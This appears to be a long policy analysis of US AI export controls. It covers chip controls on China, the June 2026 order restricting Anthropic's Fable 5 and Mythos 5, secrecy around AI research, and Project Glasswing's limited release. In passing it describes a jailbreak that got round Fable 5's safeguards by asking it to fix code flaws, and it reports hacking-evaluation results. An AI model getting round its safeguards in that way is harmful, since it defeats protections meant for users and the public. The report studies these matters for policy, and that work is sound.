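Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde expected appeals on behalf of humanity to be less successful than appeals on behalf of a nation, because people feel more loyalty to their own group and see it as having rivals. The American record so far fits this prediction. The reporting rule, the energy emergency and the designation of Anthropic were all justified by the security or prosperity of the United States, while appeals on behalf of humanity have produced no binding measures. A simpler explanation is that Congress wrote the statutes to protect the country, so a president who wanted to use them to protect humanity would still have to make a finding about national security. The appeals on behalf of humanity are also only a few weeks old.

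### Acceleration and prohibition

The belief that extremely powerful AI is coming soon can support building it faster or banning it, depending on what people also believe about who can control it and what rivals will do. Both sides have already invoked the Defense Production Act. Biden used it to watch for dangerous models, and Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a developer's restrictions.

Suppose two countries, A and B, can build superintelligence. For A, building it first and controlling it is worth 100. If B does so, A loses 100. If someone builds it and nobody can control it, A loses 1,000, and if nobody builds it, the value is 0. In a race, A has a 70% chance of winning.

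| Chance that the builder can control it | Race | Stop alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 | −109 | 0 |
| 90% | −64 | −190 | 0 |
| 50% | −480 | −550 | 0 |

Everyone in the table accepts the same forecast. Someone who is 99% sure of control wants to race, and would see a shortage of electricity as an emergency. For someone less than about 96% sure, the best outcome is for both countries to stop. But in every row, racing is better than stopping alone, so a person who thinks the technology will probably end in disaster may support a crash programme if they don't trust the other country. This helps explain why Burnham wants an international agreement first, and why a ban in one country is hard to defend without a plan for the others.

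The case against stopping alone depends on the assumption that a race doesn't affect safety, which may be wrong. If the rival took more care without a competitor, and the chance of control rose from 50% to 70%, stopping alone would be worth −370, which is better than racing at −480.

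## Export controls on AI chips and models

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. A government that fears what a foreign AI project may become can use export controls to cut off the project's supplies, even if it has no authority over the project. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since 2022, and it also controlled exports of two AI models for 18 days in June 2026.

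### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An American company that wants to sell AI chips to a university in another country first looks them up on the BIS control list, which describes items by their technical performance. If the chips are listed, the company checks whether they need a licence for that country. It also has to consider who will operate the chips (the end user) and what they will do with them (the end use). Chips that need no licence for weather forecasting may need one if the university shares them with a missile laboratory. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

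An export can also happen inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if a company in California gives controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

Most controls are public rules, but BIS can send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it published a wider rule. Nvidia received one in August 2022, six weeks before the first public controls on AI chips.

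### The reasons given for chip controls

Officials have cited both present problems and future capabilities, in different proportions at each step.

| Date | What changed | Present problems cited | Future capabilities cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance | Faster military decisions and better autonomous weapons |
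| January 2025 | The diffusion rule: licences for chips worldwide, caps for most countries, controls on some model weights | Resale of chips through third countries | AI that helps malicious actors build weapons or launch cyberattacks |
| May 2025 | Commerce stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Burdens on American companies and damage to relations with allies | Lost American innovation |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries, and for chips going to five more countries | Companies renting chips they aren't allowed to buy, and diversion | Training of advanced AI models |

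The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the 2022 rules, confirms that the official case for them was military. That case didn't mention AGI. However, in September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". This is an argument about the future, because a lead is valuable for what the leader may later do with it.

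The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to a fear that China would reach AGI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the work to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. This shows that people who took such predictions seriously were involved, but not that the predictions determined the policy, since officials worried about Chinese missiles could have written the same rule.

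The Biden administration took a longer view with the diffusion rule, which it issued in its last days. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an arms embargo got almost nothing, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, if the developer kept them private and had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations.

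The cap for a typical country in the middle tier was the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. If 29,000 chips take 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, as in the example of Biden's reporting rule, 50,000 take about 58 days. So the cap wouldn't have stopped a country from training one model at the rule's threshold, but it would have made it hard to keep up as leading developers used more and more computation. The cap limited a country's future position more than what it could do in 2025.

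In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", Just Security reports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that Commerce promised a replacement "in the future" and told its staff not to enforce the old rule in the meantime. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In guidance issued on 31 May this year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described a policy of not enforcing it.

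Policy on sales to China changed repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* then replaced a presumption that it would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. The fee is hard to explain as a security measure, because it does not make the chips less dangerous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a better reason for allowing sales in July 2025, when he argued for selling China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. He and Sullivan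 both wanted to preserve an American lead, but they disagreed about whether sales would help.

The replacement for the diffusion rule arrived in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. They also need one for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless an American company will use them. The rule took effect on 19 November and, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), formally repealed the diffusion rule.

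The new rule's stated reasons are mostly about the present. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold to the five countries would end up elsewhere. Investigators can check that by locating the chips. The rule's aim of stopping certain companies from training "advanced SI models" is about the future. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also calls the chips "super intelligence" chips, but only because September's order renamed AI.

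### The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. News Times (2026) reports that the company would need a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

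The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* confirms that the letter cited this risk, but Harvard Law Review points out that the letter didn't explain how such a service would use the models.

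Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if recalling a model for such a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

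The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises David Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's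 report could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the order withheld very little from Chinese military intelligence, which could already use Kimi.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the control altogether in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

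### Whether using a model is an export

The order depended on treating a conversation with an AI model as an export. Someone who uses Claude sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the view that remote use of software isn't an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS didn't already have it.

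Commerce can argue that AI is different because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule doesn't cover the version of an ordinary program that a customer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. This seems the better reading of the existing rules, but they are a poor fit for a technology that a rival can partly copy by using it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

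In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties also asked Lutnick what the factual basis for the order was, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies.

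Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, not is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. His answer fits the usual practice for letters about chips, but it covers only the letter and doesn't show that anyone had properly identified the two models as an emerging technology, which was the members' question.

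### Effects on allied users

The order made no exception for allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access weakened allies' cyber defences, and when access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, American organisations got it first. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task, without warning or contractual remedy. The size of the damage is unclear. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) notes that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to Mythos Preview, but that was an earlier model, which the order didn't name.

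Within two days of the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers (Fortune, 2026). France's president made a similar complaint. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, described the order in *Dependence Day?* as an extension of American efforts to contain China technologically. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees with those who saw a "kill switch" aimed at Europe and thinks the order may have reflected a real security concern. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But an allied hospital that needs the model has much the same problem whether or not Washington meant to cut it off.

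Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier AI. Downloadable models are a cheaper alternative, and Fortune (2026) noted in July that the most capable ones came from China. An order meant to keep American AI from China may therefore have led some customers to adopt Chinese models.

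### Precaution or preemption

The order had a precautionary trigger and a preemptive scope. It was prompted by an identified weakness in a particular safeguard, and officials lifted it soon after Anthropic fixed the weakness. Temporarily suspending a model while experts examine a possible flaw is a reasonable use of precaution, especially because a suspension, unlike an attack, can be reversed.

However, a precaution against the jailbreak would have applied to American users as well, since an American criminal could use it just as easily. It also wouldn't have needed to cover Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and had gone only to trusted partners. The order's restriction to foreigners and its coverage of Mythos 5 make sense only as protection against unknown foreigners who might misuse the models. This is preemption, and it had no natural limit because Commerce identified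 no particular user, plan or attack. This preemptive part of the order also caused the worldwide shutdown, since Anthropic could have changed a safeguard without knowing anyone's nationality.

### Emil Michael's threat and China's draft list

Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary arrangement in the June executive order. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo against Anthropic, was more direct in October, vowing to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that failed to cooperate with the government.

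Michael named a penalty, and the June order had shown that the government could impose it, at least until a court stopped it. The reported threat had no deadline. Its legal basis looks weak, because the regulation behind the June order requires a risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use the item, and a company can refuse to cooperate without creating that risk. But a company may not want to test this in court, since even 18 days without its best product could do it great harm. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing system for American AI models. The June letter is the only known case of compulsion so far, but counting letters would miss any company that complied because of a threat.

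On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's order did nearly the opposite, cutting off remote users. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

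China had already restricted exports of some algorithms in 2020, so the draft is not necessarily retaliation. It could affect countries that see Chinese models as a fallback if Washington restricts access to American ones. Nobody can recall models these countries have already downloaded, but Beijing could block the export of future ones.

### Have chip controls slowed China?

China's AI companies say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and money never had been. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

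The gap between Chinese and American models is larger in some areas than others. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model, with leading American models on hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it wanted, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
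| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't get those results. The comparison also can't show how much of the gap came from a shortage of chips, because Moonshot may have trained its model less on hacking.

There is also evidence that Chinese chips are replacing American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, though he was arguing for permission to sell more. China's main state fund for chipmaking raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The largest increase came after the 2022 controls, but the first two rounds came before them, so China was already trying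 to make its own chips. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Smuggling makes the effect harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Enforcement has also been uneven. S&P Global notes that by July 2026 BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It also notes that BIS was asking Congress at the time to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More recently, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

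A severe shortage of chips may cause only a modest delay. Suppose leading companies use four times as much computation each year, while better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. Their effective computation then grows eightfold a year. A rival with the same methods but a fifth of the chips trails by as long as effective computation takes to grow fivefold, which is log 5 ÷ log 8 = 0.77 years, or about nine months.

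| Rival's computation, compared with the leader's | Delay |
|---|---|
| One half | 4 months |
| One fifth | 9 months |
| One tenth | 13 months |
| One twenty-fifth | 19 months |

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. If Chinese companies would have had half as much as American ones without the controls, the controls added about five months to the American lead. If they would have had only a fifth anyway, for lack of money or electricity, the controls added nothing. Nobody knows how much they would have had, so estimates of the policy's success depend heavily on what is assumed. In the model, tightening also gets harder, because doubling a nine-month lead would mean cutting China from a fifth of American computing power to a twenty-fifth.

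### A lead for safety, or a faster race

The best argument for chip controls is that a lead gives companies time to be careful. A company nine months ahead of its rivals can spend four months testing a model without falling behind, which a company one month ahead can't do. Even a gain of five months would cover the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from Amodei's 60-day waits. Chips are also good to control because few companies can make the best ones, and governments can stop a shipment without settling when AGI will arrive.

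This argument works only if the leader uses the lead to improve safety. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead doesn't include a point at which a company should slow down, and a company that uses its nine months to build the next model faster gains no safety from them. So far Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait, and the US government has asked companies for early access of up to 30 days. The case for the controls would be much stronger if the government tied them to a requirement that companies use some of the lead for safety work.

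Critics argue that the controls help create the race that justifies them. Brookings finds that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry as a whole care more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about AGI, though some companies talk about it. If so, the United States may be trying to win a race that China has not fully entered, and could persuade China to enter it by treating AI as the key to lasting dominance. But Brookings also lists limited access to computing power among the reasons for China's priorities. Chinese companies might pursue AGI much harder if they could buy the chips, in which case the controls have weakened the race.

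Graylin and Rosenwasser object on more practical grounds that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, so the United States would do better to regulate it at home. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is evidence for the first claim, since it has now completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. But delaying the spread can still be worthwhile if people use the time to fix their software.

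The United States could also use the controls to bargain with China. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that the United States will tighten them to delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, and that China will see this as a breach of the understanding the two countries reached at Busan in October 2025. It suggests offering China tightly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. That would be risky, because China might accept the access without holding back. But the US government has already sold permission to export the H200 for a 25% fee, and it could have asked for a safety commitment instead.

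## Secrecy and restricted access in AI

Governments and companies that withhold information about a technology for fear of misuse usually justify the secrecy by predicting that somebody will use the information to do great harm. But the evidence for that prediction is often part of what they want to hide. To prove that an article would help someone build a bomb, officials would have to explain which parts are accurate, and that explanation would also help the bomb builder.

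Outsiders can infer a little from the fact that a document is secret. Suppose one document in ten is dangerous and officials hide 95% of the dangerous ones. If they also hide 30% of the harmless ones, a hidden document has about a 26% chance of being dangerous. If they hide only 5% of the harmless ones, the chance is about 68%. So secrecy is good evidence of danger only when officials rarely hide harmless documents, and outsiders usually can't find out how often officials hide them.

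### Secret from birth

In most of the American system, information becomes secret when an official decides that releasing it would damage national security. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule covers both harmless and dangerous data, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from the label alone about how dangerous the information is.

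In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, factory tours and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He accepted that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but thought a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

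The government submitted part of its evidence in secret. The magazine's lawyers got clearances to read it but couldn't discuss it with the editors, who had refused clearances because these would have limited what they could publish. While the case continued, a researcher found a report with similar weapons data on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of the design. The government dropped the case the next day, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

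Warren compared the size of the two harms but did not estimate how much an injunction would reduce the larger one. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb still needed a working fission bomb, rare materials and many engineers, and it could get the basic idea elsewhere. Nobody has shown that any country used Morland's article.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A blueprint for a bomb is a data hazard. The general idea behind the bomb is an idea hazard, because a skilled team may need nothing more to build it. Pointing to a dangerous possibility that is already public creates an attention hazard, because it saves an enemy from having to search through many other possibilities.

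Morland's article was mainly an idea hazard, and the lawsuit created an attention hazard because it revealed that a magazine had come close to the truth. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way. Silence can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

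Bostrom sets out to catalogue the possible harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, so the catalogue isn't enough to decide whether to publish. A description of a software flaw, for example, helps both the attacker and the engineer who has to fix it.

Bostrom also points out that a country's military research is hazardous if rivals can steal the results. If the leading country can't protect its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead, inventing faster may only give everyone more destructive weapons sooner. It might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

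### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a different conclusion in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted American companies to keep moving quickly but to guard model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build AGI, much more securely. His argument has six premises, and some have held up better than others.

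One premise behind secrecy in AI is that AGI is a few years away and will decide military competition. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive in 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny. The date looks much more plausible now that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The claim that AGI will decide military competition is still untested.

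**Stolen weights or methods would give a rival most of the benefit.** This is clearly true of weights, which are a file that anyone with enough chips can run. For methods, Aschenbrenner estimated that well-kept secrets could be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much computation. If effective computation grows eightfold a year, as in the earlier chip controls example, that is a lead of 13 to 27 months. Epoch AI estimated that the actual gap averaged seven months. The gap could be smaller because the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner predicted they would within two years, because Chinese researchers made the same discoveries themselves, or because the secrets were less useful than he thought, and we can't tell which from its size.

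There is good evidence that foreign spies will try to steal AI technology and are able to do so. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China's Communist Party seems to regard hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. Aschenbrenner cites the indictment of a Google engineer accused of copying AI code into a notes app, saving it as PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. He also reports that Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

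**The United States needs its lead to make AI safe.** Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none. As with chip controls, the lead helps only if companies use it for safety work.

**Security can preserve a lead even if it slows research.** Aschenbrenner argues that keeping an advantage while working at 90% speed is better than working at full speed and losing everything to theft. Suppose a rival would stay two months behind if it could steal the leader's work, but would start nine months behind and advance at the leader's old pace if it couldn't. Security then gives the leader seven extra months. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so the leader stays better off for nearly six years. A 50% slowdown uses up the gain in 14 months. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts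 that security good enough to stop a state would slow research "a lot", including research on safety.

Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can provide enough security. He quotes an unnamed expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights from a company that had made an all-out private effort to protect them. Governments can vet staff and imprison leakers, but they lose secrets too, and his list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He also favours a government AGI project, which raises separate questions about who would control it.

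Aschenbrenner's main historical example is also less clear than he suggests. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out that impurities had probably spoiled the result, and army officials judged that purer graphite would cost too much. Secrecy may have helped, but the German project also had far less money and fewer people than the American one. The Manhattan Project's much stricter secrecy didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing bomb designs to Moscow.

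*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. That is a reason to be careful with the language, but a company still has to protect its weights because thieves may try to steal them however AI is described.

### From the essay to policy

Others have since made narrower proposals. CNAS (2025) recommended that the government work with AI companies to raise security requirements for their offices and data centres. A talk published as *Security* describes a task force of about 40 people who want to give American companies the option, within three years, of "security level 5", the highest level on RAND's scale. A company at that level would have a chance of resisting a determined attack by the most capable states.

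*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes vetting staff according to the risk they pose, so that companies can keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. This is much better than excluding foreigners, who make up a large share of the field. Hendrycks and colleagues put more emphasis on keeping model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, which is easier than keeping them from Chinese intelligence. They also say that balancing security and productivity has no purely technical solution.

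In the most recent plan, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". There is a sound economic reason for this. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the company loses some business, but other people bear most of the harm, so a company left to itself will probably spend too little on security. This reasoning applies to theft, and doesn't show that the government should also decide what researchers may publish or who may use a model.

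### Four kinds of withholding

People often use "security" for four practices that prevent different harms.

| What someone withholds | What this can prevent | Main cost | What outsiders can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief running the model without its safeguards | Slower work inside the company | How the model behaves, if they can use it |
| Research | Rivals copying a method | Other scientists can't correct it or build on it | Results, but not how the company got them |
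| Access to a model | Criminals using it, or rivals training on its answers | Some defenders go without | Whatever the chosen users and testers report |
| Government orders | Attackers learning about a flaw before anyone fixes it | Companies can't learn the rule, and the public can't contest it | Very little |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because theft is irreversible and the public loses little when weights are guarded. Keeping research unpublished is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had already stopped publishing their advances. A general ban on publication would also cover findings about how models deceive people or escape control, which rival companies need to know.

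Secret orders have the weakest justification because officials may need to hide the details of a flaw, but they can usually publish the legal basis, the general reason and what a company must do to comply. After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Just Security pointed out that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing such guidance.

The voluntary arrangement that followed has been secretive too. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many of its details remained confidential. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration still hadn't published its framework in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share models with other governments. Such sharing matters because a foreign government had carried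 out one of the best outside tests of a restricted model.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release that model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws.

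Anthropic said the partners needed a head start because Mythos Preview could already surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and other developers would soon have similar models, perhaps without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws but couldn't describe most of them without helping attackers. It gave details of some that developers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document's text that changes if the text does. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written exactly that text in April, but they can't tell how many false alarms it left out.

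In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie objected that Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the unfiltered model flagged sound code. They compared the announcement to a highlight reel, but still thought that holding the model back was a sign of seriousness.

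Evidence arrived over the next two months. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

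In May Anthropic gave a partial answer about false alarms. The model had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. These good results apply to all 6,202 only if the checked flaws were typical of the rest.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence and split Anthropic's claim into two. The first was that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, or turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

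The second claim, about finding flaws, was harder to check. Records of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on searching, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage might lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Researchers could settle much of this by giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and the same unpatched code.

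Epoch AI confirmed the part that mattered more to the decision. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to build exploits as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release. So the restriction had a real basis, although no benchmark can measure how many attacks a public release would have caused.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on a simulated attack of the same length, well short of Mythos Preview's 22, which suggests the head start lasted at least three months.

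Maintainers of open-source software patched flaws more slowly than Anthropic found them. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 75, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A head start of a few months is much less useful if volunteers can't patch the flaws in that time.

### Who decides, and who goes without

Anthropic alone chose which organisations could defend themselves first. In June it added about 150 more, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Setting priorities by the number of people at risk is sensible, but it favours large organisations almost by definition. A start-up that competes with a partner has to secure its code with a weaker model, and customers may reasonably prefer the partner's product.

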